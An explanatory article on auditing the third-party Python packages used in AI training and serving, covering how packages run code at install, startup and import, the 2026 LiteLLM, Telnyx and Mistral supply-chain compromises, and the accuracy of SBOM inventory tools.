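# Auditing the third-party software in AI training and serving for tampering and data theft

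## What AI pipelines install and how it can run hostile code

Auditing third-party software means finding out whose code a system runs and what that code could do if an attacker controlled it. This is a large job for AI systems because outsiders write most of their code. An engineer who adapts a language model to a new task may write a few hundred lines, while the libraries that do the arithmetic, read the data and answer users' requests come from public servers. An update to any of these libraries can put changed code on machines that hold model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), private data and the keys to cloud accounts.

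AI pipelines install third-party software as packages, which are bundles of code that authors publish under a name and a version number. Users download packages from a registry, a public server such as PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python or npm for JavaScript. AI software relies heavily on Python, so PyPI matters most. Any developer may publish there. A package that a project needs in order to run is a dependency, and one installed only because another package needs it is a transitive dependency.

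Installing one package can bring in many others. In bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth*, a maintainer of several Python packaging tools shows that installing Flask, a library for web applications, installs seven packages, including MarkupSafe, which two of the others need. AI libraries can bring in far more. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025), counted 305 direct and transitive dependencies for transformers, a widely used library for loading language models, against 14 for requests, a library for web traffic. The 14 includes packages that only the library's own developers need, and the 305 presumably does too, so an ordinary install brings in fewer.

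In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference AI stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, from data brokers to model servers. The projects declare 4,664 packages, and the full dependency chain contains 11,508. Transitive dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. No company runs exactly this stack, so the totals are better read as an order of magnitude. If anything, they are too low, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the dependencies of the C and C++ components.

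### From one command to running code

When an engineer runs `pip install` with a package name, pip, Python's standard installer, chooses a version of that package and of everything the package needs. This step is called resolving. According to the pip documentation's *pip install* page, pip takes the latest version that satisfies the stated constraints. This brings in bug fixes, but it also helps attackers. A request for Flask "2.0 or later" that fetched a sound release yesterday will fetch a hostile one today if an attacker published it overnight under a higher number. pip leaves an already installed version alone unless someone asks for an upgrade, so the machines most exposed to a fresh hostile release are those that start from nothing each time, such as container builds and automated test jobs.

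pip then downloads the package in one of two forms. A wheel is a prebuilt archive of the files to install, which pip unpacks. A source distribution contains the raw source code, which pip must first build into a wheel. pip uses the source distribution when no suitable wheel exists (Python Packaging User Guide, *Package Formats*). To build the wheel, pip unpacks the source into a temporary directory, creates a separate build environment if the package needs one, installs the build tools there, and starts a process that produces the wheel. It then deletes the build environment and the unpacked source (pradyunsg.me, 2022). The build tools are packages too, but an inventory of the machine taken after the deletion will not show them.

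Finally, the engineer's program imports the package, which loads its code into memory, and calls its functions. A package can run code before this point, though many people assume it can't.

### Four moments at which a package can act

Hostile code can first run when pip builds a source distribution. Many packages include a script, `setup.py`, that Python runs to do the build, and the script can contain any code. pip's maintainers write on the pip documentation's *Secure installs* page that pip by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, add that `setup.py` can run even when a package is only downloaded. An engineer can make pip refuse source distributions by setting the variable `PIP_ONLY_BINARY` to `:all:`. Failed installs will then name the packages that have no wheel, a technique described in the setuptools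 documentation's *Drawbacks of installing source distributions (sdist) and how to improve reproducibility*. The setting stops package code from running at the build step but not at the other three moments.

An installed Python package can run code even if nobody imports it. Each time the Python interpreter starts, it imports the `site` module before running the user's program. `site` looks in the directories where installed packages live, usually `site-packages`, and reads every file whose name ends in `.pth`. These files are meant to add directories to Python's search path, one per line. For backward compatibility, however, `site` executes any line that begins with the word `import`, according to the *site* page of the Python documentation. It then tries to import two more modules, `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`, which administrators use to adjust an installation. All of these files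 are startup hooks. Installing a wheel only copies files, but those files can include a startup hook, which then runs in every Python process in that environment.

In Cisco Talos's tests, a `.pth` file opened the Windows calculator every time Python was invoked, even when the invocation failed. Their test `sitecustomize.py` ran when they used `pip freeze`, which lists installed packages, so an engineer who uses that command to look for a bad package may run its code. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM also used a `.pth` file. Python's `-S` switch turns off `site`, the module that processes both files at startup, but `site` also puts `site-packages` on the search path, so most programs would then fail to find their libraries. A virtual environment (a separate set of packages for one project) limits which Python processes run the hook, but not what the hook can reach, because the environment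 shares the machine's files and network.

Python's developers have begun to change how installed packages run code at startup. Python 3.15 came out on 9 October 2026, according to *Python 3.15 稳定版发布，默认采用 UTF-8 编码*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). It introduces `.start` files, which name a function to call at startup instead of holding a line of code, and Python 3.18 will ignore `import` lines in `.pth` files. The change gives auditors something to read but does not protect against a malicious installed package running code at startup, a threat the Python Steering Council described as "unchanged" in *PEP 829*, its decision to accept the change.

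Hostile code can run when a program imports a package. Python runs the package's `__init__.py` file on import, and attackers put code there because few people read that file. Hostile code can also be set to run only when a program calls one of the package's functions. Cisco Talos demonstrated this with a package that had an unrelated name but contained a folder called `pandas`, after the popular data library. This was possible because a package's install name need not match its import name. Installing the package overwrote part of the real pandas, and the planted code ran when a script called the library's ordinary function for reading JSON files.

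*Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a study of 370 Python packages, lists 155 instances of install-time execution and 25 of import-time execution. These counts probably overstate how much a ban on source distributions would help an AI company. An attacker with a throwaway package wants the code to run at install, because nobody may ever import it, but one who controls a library that thousands of programs already import can wait for an import.

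### What there is to steal or change

Cesarano and Monperrus divide AI software into layers for data, training and inference, on top of shared infrastructure. Here is what an attacker could gain from each type of machine.

| Stage | What a hostile package finds | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Raw documents, cleaned datasets, labels, logs of users' past requests, storage keys | Which examples reach training, and with what labels |
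| Training cluster | Datasets, training code, saved copies of the weights, cloud credentials | The weights, or the settings of a run |
| Model store | Finished weights for many models | The file that every later user loads |
| Inference server | Weights in memory, user prompts, model outputs | Answers, and the filters that screen them |
| Model gateway | Keys for several model providers, prompts from many applications | Which model answers, and what it receives |
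| Build system | Credentials for registries, model stores and production clusters | The software that all the other stages install |

A model gateway is a service that passes requests from an organisation's applications to various model providers. In early 2026, attackers compromised the gateway software LiteLLM. Gateways attract attackers because one process handles everyone's prompts and holds everyone's provider keys.

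The build system is an even more valuable target for attackers. A single system may build container images, publish packages, export models and deploy them, with credentials for each task. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compromised build system still produces valid signatures, because the legitimate system does the signing.

An attacker with this access can send secrets out (exfiltration) or change what the pipeline computes or produces (tampering). *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of exfiltration, a PyPI package called gmgeoip that reads the machine's file of user accounts, encodes the contents and posts them to an outside web address. Tampering may not involve any outside connection. Python does not isolate packages that run in the same process, so a hostile package can change values that other code relies on. Gao and colleagues demonstrated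 this with a dependency that imports PyTorch, the machine-learning library, and sets its value of pi to 3.0. Every later use of that value in the same program is wrong, whatever the order of imports. A hostile function can also alter variables in the function that called it, even if they were never passed to it.

Pi itself is of little concern, but the same technique can weaken a model's defences against manipulated inputs. Gao and colleagues designed it for a service that already watches for suspicious system calls and network traffic. It remains a demonstration, and the real attacks on machine-learning frameworks that they knew of had targeted the operating system in the usual way.

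Recovery also differs between data theft and tampering. An organisation can replace a stolen key within the hour, but it cannot recall stolen weights or prompts. After tampering, everything the pipeline produced in the meantime is suspect. Repeating a training run does not produce identical weights, even with the same procedure on the same machines, so nobody can clear a suspect model by retraining it and comparing files.

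### Why vulnerability scanners miss new malware

A vulnerable package differs from a malicious one in that its flaw is accidental. In 2024, for example, the template library Jinja2 had a flaw that let an attacker who controlled certain inputs run scripts in visitors' browsers, which version 3.1.3 fixed. Such flaws are common. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found 388 outside packages in open-source language-model projects and collected 890 known vulnerabilities in such dependencies.

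Tools such as pip-audit look for these flaws by comparing the names and versions of installed packages with a database of published reports, without analysing what the code does. A newly published malicious release has no entry, so it passes. According to Cisco Talos, registries remove malicious packages within hours, but the payload can run within minutes of installation and the theft can finish within an hour. Malware reports eventually reach the databases, and a scan can then show an organisation that it installed a malicious release.

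The remedies also pull against each other. The cure for a vulnerability is a prompt upgrade, and prompt upgrades are how hostile releases spread.

### Three routes in

The easiest route is to publish a new package with a misleading name. *CHASE* (2026) analyzes one example, ethereim, whose name is one letter different from the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Its `setup.py` checked whether it was running on Windows, then decrypted and ran hidden code that fetched the next stage from a remote server. Guo and colleagues found only 2,283 distinct malicious snippets in 8,543 malicious packages, because attackers often release batches of packages containing identical code. In a more dangerous variant, dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package under the same name as a company's private one. If the company has told pip to search both places, pip gives neither priority and takes the best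 match by version number.

A hijacked release is harder to spot because the package name is correct and the project has a legitimate history. In May 2022, attackers took over ctx, a Python package that had not been updated since 2014. The maintainer's email domain had lapsed, so the attackers registered it, took control of the account and published a version that stole Amazon cloud credentials. According to bernat.tech, the malicious version went unnoticed for about ten days, at roughly 2,000 downloads a day.

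The third route is through a compromised build tool. The attacker targets the release pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and publish software, and may never change the package's source code. In the GhostAction attack of September 2025, attackers planted code in the pipelines of more than 570 GitHub repositories and stole over 3,300 secrets, including PyPI publishing tokens. Attackers can use a stolen publishing token to release a malicious version of another package. This happened to LiteLLM in early 2026, when a compromised dependency in its pipeline let attackers publish a version with a backdoor.

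### The order of an audit

An auditor starts with what is present and ends with what to do when everything else has failed.

1. List every package, model file and build tool in use, including the transitive dependencies.
2. Fix which versions machines may install, with lockfiles that record exact files and cooldowns that hold back new releases.
3. Check which source repository and release pipeline produced each file.
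4. Scan the code itself for malicious behaviour, startup hooks included.
5. Inspect model files, because some formats, notably Python's pickle, can run code when a program loads them.
6. Review the plugins and tool servers that AI systems connect to, and the coding agents that install packages on their own.
7. Restrict what each process can read and which outside addresses it can contact, and watch for departures.
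8. Prepare the response to a malicious package, from isolating machines to replacing every key the package could have read.

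## How malicious releases have reached AI software

Attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway to more than 100 language models, on PyPI in 2026. In March they used a stolen publishing token, and in October they used the project's own release pipeline. The cloud security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026). PyPI removed the malicious releases within three hours both times, but LiteLLM is installed so often that many users could have installed them by then.

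### March: the leak came from a security scanner

The March attack started with Trivy, an open-source security scanner made by Aqua Security. Attackers had already broken into Trivy once. Aqua disclosed that breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. Aqua said the replacement took a few days, and that an attacker with one token that still worked could have copied the new credentials as Aqua issued them (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026).

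On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). The group also took over the GitHub Actions that run Trivy. An Action is a ready-made pipeline step that projects call by name and tag (usually a version number), and whoever controls the Action's repository can move a tag to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags on one Trivy Action, and all seven on another, to malicious code. A project that used one of these tags would run the attackers' code at its next build, even if it had chosen that version months earlier.

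That code searched the memory of the program that runs GitHub's pipeline jobs and the usual places where credentials are stored. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain whose name misspelled Aqua Security's. If the connection failed and the job had a usable GitHub token, the code created a public repository and uploaded the stolen data there. So a pipeline that could reach only GitHub might still have leaked its secrets.

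LiteLLM's pipeline ran the security scanner Trivy without pinning its version, and a malicious version of the scanner leaked the project's PyPI publishing token, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). Such a token works from any computer until someone revokes it, so the attackers didn't need to change LiteLLM's source code or pipeline. They appear to have uploaded malicious code straight to PyPI, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

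Between compromising Trivy and LiteLLM, TeamPCP attacked npm packages and Checkmarx, and each theft supplied credentials or methods for the next. From 20 March, the group ran a worm on npm that stole publishing tokens from infected machines and looked up which packages each token could publish. The worm then republished those packages with its own code inside, raising their version numbers and keeping the original descriptions to avoid suspicion. It reached 28 packages from one publisher and 16 from another. On 23 March, the group attacked Checkmarx, a second security vendor, and altered its GitHub Actions and editor extensions.

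### What versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 did

TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub.

In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in `proxy_server.py`, the file for LiteLLM's gateway server. The code ran only when a program imported that part of the package, so it did not affect developers who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models. The next version kept this code and added a startup hook, `litellm_init.pth`, which needed no import.

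*LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by FutureSearch, the AI research company where an engineer discovered the attack, counts every pip install of LiteLLM 1.82.8 as an infection because pip itself starts Python. This is slightly too strong, because pip is already running when it copies the malicious hook into place. The hook runs when the next Python process starts, which may be seconds later on a build machine but never happened on some machines. In practice, auditors should still treat every install as an infection, because it is very hard to prove that no Python process started afterwards.

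According to Datadog Security Labs, both versions carried the same payload, which worked like this:

1. It collected environment variables, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud and database credentials, Kubernetes data, shell history, cryptocurrency wallets and pipeline secrets.
2. It encrypted the collection with a fresh AES-256 key, then encrypted that key with the attackers' RSA-4096 public key, so that only the attackers could read the result.
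3. It sent the result to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain that LiteLLM does not own.
4. It installed itself as a background service under the name `sysmon`, so that it would survive the removal of the package.
5. It polled a second domain for further code, and ran whatever the attackers placed there.
6. If it found a usable Kubernetes service token, it created privileged containers on the cluster's machines. Kubernetes is software that manages containers across many computers, so one infected container could put the whole cluster in the attackers' hands.

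Because of the last two steps, an AI company that runs its training jobs on a shared Kubernetes cluster could have lost control of all of them after one developer tool installed LiteLLM.

The hijacked PyPI releases of LiteLLM did not affect people who ran its official Docker image, because the maintainers built the image from a fixed list of dependencies and did not use those releases.

### A bug in the malware gave it away

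Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, found the malware because it crashed his laptop. He later published a timed transcript of his investigation, *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (FutureSearch, 2026).

At 10:58, six minutes after the upload of 1.82.8, McMahon's code editor started a plugin that needed LiteLLM. The editor used `uvx`, a command that fetches a package and its dependencies and runs it, and it installed 77 packages. McMahon had not asked for LiteLLM himself. His own project was safe because it used version 1.70.4 and excluded 1.77.3 and later, but the plugin had no such limit.

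The startup hook launched a second Python process to run the payload. That process read the same hook and launched a third, and so on. By 11:09 the laptop had about 11,000 processes and McMahon forced it to shut down. The malware had begun to install its background service two minutes earlier, but the file it was writing was still empty.

He then investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which at first wrongly ruled out malware and attributed the flood of processes to ordinary developer tools, including Claude Code itself. It found the hook at 11:40, after McMahon kept pressing it. At 11:58 he had it download a fresh copy of 1.82.8 inside an isolated container to confirm that the file came from PyPI, and he emailed PyPI's security team. He published a warning at 12:02.

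Automated scanners detected the malicious LiteLLM releases without relying on the bug, but on the morning of 24 March nobody had told PyPI. The security company Sonatype blocked the releases for its customers within seconds, according to its *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026). OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), the entry for LiteLLM in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, includes a finding against 1.82.8 by a scanner from the Open Source Security Foundation, timed at 11:15. The database did not import that finding until 26 March.

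Attackers also tried to bury the warnings by using bot accounts to flood the GitHub discussion where LiteLLM's users were sharing information. According to FutureSearch, Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy found that 76% of these accounts had earlier been used to bury reports about Trivy.

### Why the exposure figures for March differ

Sources differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available and how many times they were downloaded. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads, while FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. LiteLLM's statement gives about 40 minutes, Sonatype gives at least two hours, and Snyk gives about three.

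The short figures are based on a quarantine time of 11:25 UTC, which cannot be right because McMahon downloaded the malicious version 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the 10:39 upload, which is also 11:58, the same minute as McMahon's email. Adding 2 hours 32 minutes to 10:39 puts the quarantine at about 13:11.

The source of the 11:25 quarantine time is less clear. Wiz gave the same time but put publication at about 8:30, which makes the window nearly three hours. The 8:30 start is wrong too, since the upload times of 10:39 and 10:52 are well established. Combining the correct start, 10:39, with the wrong end, 11:25, gives 46 minutes.

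The download counts differ because they cover different periods. FutureSearch queried PyPI's public download logs, which Google hosts on BigQuery, for only the 46 minutes it believed the releases were up, and found about 1,000 downloads a minute. The remaining 72,000 or so in PyPI's total would then fall in the next 106 minutes, at about 700 a minute. PyPI's figures are better for the whole incident, but FutureSearch's are still useful for the split between versions, with 32,464 downloads of 1.82.8 and 14,532 of 1.82.7 in its 46 minutes.

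These numbers don't measure how many victims there were. An automated build that starts from nothing 20 times in an hour may download the package 20 times, and some people who downloaded 1.82.7 never ran the gateway code. But one download can end up in a container image that hundreds of machines run.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. The number of linked domains is a better measure of the attack's reach than the number of downloads, though it does not show how deeply the attackers got into each company.

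### October: the key that nobody revoked

In March, a leaked token was enough to publish a LiteLLM release. LiteLLM then moved releases to a private repository, adopted Trusted Publishing, signed its container images, and limited publishing to one account tied to a particular laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. These changes addressed that weakness, but the October attackers came in through the people who controlled the release process.

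*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's final account. On 27 May someone committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained a master key to a deployment of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit does not remove copies that other people have already made, so the key remained usable for four and a half months.

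On 10 October an attacker gained use of a GitHub login that LiteLLM's team had given to an agent platform. The platform needed a login, but a service account with access to a few repositories would have been enough. The team had instead given it an unrestricted token, created with GitHub's command-line tool, that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when they use this kind of token. From that day the attacker could do almost anything in LiteLLM's repositories.

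The attacker used this access to commit to branches of internal repositories, which triggered pipeline jobs that sent out whatever secrets those jobs could read. These included the GitHub tokens of two more engineers and keys to other internal systems, where the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI model providers.

To publish a malicious release, the attacker had to change where the release process fetched LiteLLM's source code. The attacker first submitted a normal-looking proposal to change the release repository, but it failed because the repository restricted who could approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change directly. After that, the release process fetched its code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen.

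Releases also needed approval from the account tied to the office device. Earlier that week, however, the team had relaxed this rule to ship bug fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang point out that an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate accounts so that the logs would look ordinary. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used a third account to delete the records of the pipeline runs.

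Several news reports from that week give the company's working theory of 21 October, that the tokens leaked through the logs of an internal LiteLLM server with a recently patched flaw. Jensen and Wang's account of 23 October replaced that theory.

### Version 1.107.0 and its three extra files

The pipeline built, signed and published LiteLLM 1.107.0 on 21 October, with valid signatures. The malicious code was absent from the version 1.107.0 source on the real GitHub repository. In UTC, the day went as follows:

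- **11:39:** The pipeline uploaded seven wheels to PyPI, for Windows, macOS and Linux.
- **11:46:** The Docker tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` began to serve the malicious build.
- **Shortly before 13:00:** LiteLLM's staff learned of the release. In California, where the company's clock was running, it was not yet 6 a.m.
- **13:23:** PyPI downloads stopped.
- **13:51:** The images were no longer available from GitHub's container registry.
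- **14:20:** LiteLLM removed the images from Docker Hub, after waking the people who had access.

The release was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and on Docker Hub for about two and a half hours. Unlike in March, people who ran the official Docker image were exposed, and many of them would have been using the `latest` tag. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not exposed.

Detection was much faster than in March. Several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). LiteLLM's staff learned of it more than an hour later, which again suggests that alerting someone who could act took longer than finding the malware.

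Every wheel contained three added files that pip copied to the top of `site-packages`. The first, `cook.pth`, was a startup hook whose only instruction was to import the second, `cook.py`, which unpacked and ran a credential stealer. The third, `sitecustomize.py`, also ran whenever Python started. It launched a background process that checked a file on GitHub every hour for the name of a server, then downloaded and ran code from that server. The GitHub file was empty when researchers at the security company Socket looked at it on 21 October, but the stealer didn't depend on it.

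The stealer also left a marker on the machine after its first run. The March payload had brought down McMahon's laptop by repeatedly launching itself. A marker is a simple way to avoid that, though OSV's description does not establish that this was its purpose.

The October stealer took the same kinds of cloud, server and pipeline credentials as the March one, plus saved browser passwords, cookies and browsing history. It also searched for the login files of AI coding tools such as Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. For companies that ran LiteLLM as a gateway, it tried to read the stored provider keys and model settings from the gateway's database. Socket's researchers caution that this shows what the attackers wanted, not that they got it from any particular victim. Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours later to see whether the keys gave access to paid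 AI models.

Published accounts of the October incident give no download count, but Socket's figure of about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week allows a rough estimate. That is some 2,300 downloads a minute, or about 240,000 of all versions over 104 minutes. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of installs in March fetched the newest version. If this still held in October, PyPI served 1.107.0 roughly 100,000 times. The true number could be well below that, because the March incident had given users good reason to pin their versions. The estimate also excludes Docker images.

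### Telnyx, Mistral and Ultralytics

Three days after the March attack on LiteLLM, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of telnyx, a Python library for telephone services. PyPI traced this attack, like the one on LiteLLM, to a token exposed through Trivy. When a program imported the library, the malicious code downloaded what looked like a sound file, `ringtone.wav`, and extracted the payload from the audio data. Datadog Security Labs found that the payload encrypted stolen credentials with the same RSA key as in the LiteLLM attack, which is strong evidence of a common author. PyPI quarantined telnyx 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. This took longer than for LiteLLM, although the telnyx quarantine, unlike LiteLLM's, was triggered automatically by reports from people PyPI trusts.

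On 11 May researchers at the security company Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI releases was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the official Python library for the models of the French company Mistral, and its malicious code ran on import. LiteLLM (2026) explained that, although it can send requests to Mistral's models, it does so over ordinary web connections and never installs the mistralai package. Doing without a library protects a project from malicious releases of that library, a simple defence that is rarely mentioned.

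In December 2024 an intruder published two malicious versions of Ultralytics, a package for detecting objects in images. Both installed a program that mines cryptocurrency. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that the founder, Glenn Jocher, removed them and released a clean version, 8.3.43. Users then reported malicious code in 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. If they were right, the intruder probably still had access after the clean-up, much as TeamPCP did after Aqua's.

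### Entry points compared

| | LiteLLM, 24 March | Telnyx, 27 March | LiteLLM, 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | PyPI token leaked through Trivy | PyPI token leaked through Trivy | GitHub owner's token, reached with an unrevoked master key |
| Who published | Attackers, directly to PyPI | Attackers, directly to PyPI | LiteLLM's own release pipeline |
| Trigger | Import of the gateway code (1.82.7) or any Python start (1.82.8) | Import | Any Python start |
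| Target | Credentials, and control of Kubernetes clusters | Credentials and sensitive files | Credentials, including AI tool logins and model provider keys |
| Time to discovery | 1 h 19 min to the first report to PyPI | 1 h 45 min to the first report to PyPI | About 6 min |
| Who discovered it | An engineer whose laptop crashed | People who report malware to PyPI | Several security companies |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min | 1 h 44 min |

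In every column, the attacker started with a working credential and did not need to find a flaw in the package. Two of the credentials in these chains had already been marked for replacement, Aqua's after the breach it disclosed on 1 March and LiteLLM's master key after 27 May. Even a careful check of LiteLLM's source code would not have caught either attack, because the malicious code was never in the project's official source.

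### Have attackers altered a model?

None of the attacks above is known to have changed a model's weights, its training data or a training run. The attackers stole credentials and, in the Ultralytics case, computing power. The earlier real attacks that Gao and colleagues knew of were also conventional. The most destructive code in TeamPCP's campaign was unrelated to AI too. It wiped Kubernetes machines whose time zone and language settings indicated that they were in Iran.

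The public record offers only limited reassurance about tampering, because it would under-represent any cases that occurred. Key theft comes to light when someone uses the keys or when an archive of them surfaces, as happened in August. A model that behaves slightly differently after a bad training run leaves investigators much less to find. Both LiteLLM payloads could fetch and run new code at any time, and in March the malware tried to take over whole clusters. An attacker in that position would have needed only a different second payload to change a dataset or a saved model.

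## Listing what is installed

Much of the software on an AI company's machines is installed without anyone asking for it, as LiteLLM was on Callum McMahon's laptop. An audit therefore begins with an inventory of every package and library in use, exact enough that someone can search it for one bad version.

### Three places to look

The quickest way to list a project's dependencies is to read the files that declare them. Python projects name their dependencies in files such as `requirements.txt`, and a lockfile, if there is one, adds exact versions for the transitive dependencies. Reading these files is safe, but some inventory tools do more than read them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, compared six inventory tools and found that some, such as cdxgen, query package managers or try to install the software to work out what it needs.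 If a dependency is a hostile source distribution, a tool that tries to install it could run its code.

Declared lists also depend on what developers write down. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* examined the code of 52 open-source language models. Only 30 repositories had a `requirements.txt` or `setup.py`, with 11.9 entries on average, while the average repository imported 39 packages. The 39 appears to include Python's built-in modules, which would make the real gap smaller. One model's list is also a poor guide to another's, because 60.1% of the packages appeared in only one repository.

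An auditor can instead check which packages are installed. For each package, pip leaves a directory in `site-packages` whose name contains the package's name and version, so a directory called `litellm-1.82.8.dist-info` is enough evidence that version 1.82.8 of litellm was installed. Listing the directories is safer than running `pip freeze`, which prints the same information but can set off a startup hook.

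The third method is to examine container images and the compiled files inside them. Scanners such as Syft and Trivy find both Linux and Python packages. A hijacked release of Trivy leaked LiteLLM's publishing token, so the list should include the scanner itself, and the scanner should run where there are no credentials to steal.

These methods produce different lists for the same machine. Suppose a model server has two lines in its `requirements.txt`, `torch` and `opencv-python` (an image-processing library), and a start script that runs `pip install litellm` each time the container starts. The team built the container image in February, and a container started from it at 11:00 UTC on 24 March.

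| Component | Declared requirements | Installed environment | Scan of the stored image |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch, opencv-python | Names only | Exact versions | Exact versions |
| numpy, which opencv-python needs | Missing | Exact version | Exact version |
| litellm, from the start script | Missing | 1.82.8 | Missing |
| OpenSSL, from the image's Linux distribution | Missing | Missing | Exact version |
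| FFmpeg, a video library inside the opencv-python wheel | Missing | Missing | A file, perhaps with no version |
| Graphics driver library, from the host machine | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Build tools that pip deleted after use | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Only the installed environment shows the malicious package. Scanning the running container's files, rather than the stored image, would find it too.

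### What an SBOM records

Most tools write their inventory as an SBOM (software bill of materials), a list that other programs can read. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main formats, and an auditor can use either. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and organisations often prefer it for tracking licences and origins. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and is more popular for managing vulnerabilities.

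Wang and colleagues print part of a CycloneDX file for deepface, a face-recognition project. One entry gives the name facenet-pytorch, the version 2.5.3, the MIT licence and the package URL, or purl, `pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3`. A purl combines the registry, name and version so that a program can look the package up in a database.

Five fields matter most for an audit:

- **Name:** this must be the name on the registry, which may differ from the name in the code.
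- **Exact version:** "1.80 or later" does not tell anyone whether the machine has 1.82.8.
- **Hash:** this is a fingerprint of the file. It separates two files that share a label, such as the sound and malicious LiteLLM images that both carried the Docker tag `latest` in October.
- **Origin:** the registry or address matters when a public package has the same name as a private one.
- **Dependency links:** these show which package brought in which other package.

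The US minimum elements for an SBOM, published in 2021 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), are each component's supplier, name, version and another unique identifier, along with dependency relationships, the SBOM's author and a timestamp. They don't include a hash or a download address. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, checked SBOMs that GitHub generated for 10,000 popular repositories. None met the NTIA minimum, because none named a supplier.

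### How accurate the tools are for Python

Researchers measure a tool's accuracy by comparing its output with a true list of packages. According to *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), they have either derived that list from real projects, for instance from the package manager's output, or built synthetic projects with known contents. Both 2026 comparisons below used real Python projects. Precision is the share of the packages a tool listed that are on the true list, and recall is the share of the true list that the tool found. Version accuracy covers only the packages that the tool found.

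| Tool | Bhuiyan and colleagues, 200 repositories: precision / recall / version accuracy | Wang and colleagues, up to 100 repositories: precision / recall / version accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% / 66.4% / 69.8% | 14.5% / 24.4% / 11.1% |
| GitHub | 33.7% / 57.3% / 21.6% | 73.8% / 58.5% / 64.3% |
| Syft | 13.2% / 34.1% / 31.0% | 17.7% / 12.4% / 18.0% |
| Trivy | 20.3% / 32.3% / 27.4% | Not tested |
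| cdxgen | Not tested | 29.8% / 43.0% / 15.3% |
| ort | Not tested | 12.0% / 16.9% / 6.0% |
| scancode | Not tested | Found no correct packages |

Microsoft's tool is the best in one study and among the worst in the other, probably because the studies built their correct package lists differently. Bhuiyan and colleagues installed each project in a fresh environment and ran `pip freeze`. Wang and colleagues combined what each project declared with what its code imported, and checked the result by hand. In their list, 74.4% of packages had no stated version, and a tool's answer for those packages counted as correct only if it left the version blank. A tool that works out which version pip would install therefore scores higher under the first method than the second. The first method is closer to what an auditor wants to know. GitHub's score in the second study covers only 36 repositories.

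Multiplying recall by version accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often a tool lists an installed package at the correct version. For Bhuiyan and colleagues' Python projects, that is about 46% for Microsoft's tool and 9 to 12% for the other three. These rates are too low to rely on when searching for a specific version such as 1.82.8. However, both studies ran the tools on source repositories, so the scores measure only the first method, reading declarations, and not how well Syft or Trivy reads a finished image.

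Missing versions often come from the projects themselves. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 Python dependencies that lacked a version in GitHub's SBOMs, and developers had listed 62% of them in `requirements.txt` without one. GitHub's tool also omits the dependencies of any unversioned package. For JavaScript projects with lockfiles, the same tool reached 88.2% precision, 86.7% recall and 90.4% version accuracy. That test was easier because the lockfile was also the list the results were checked against, but the difference from Python is large.

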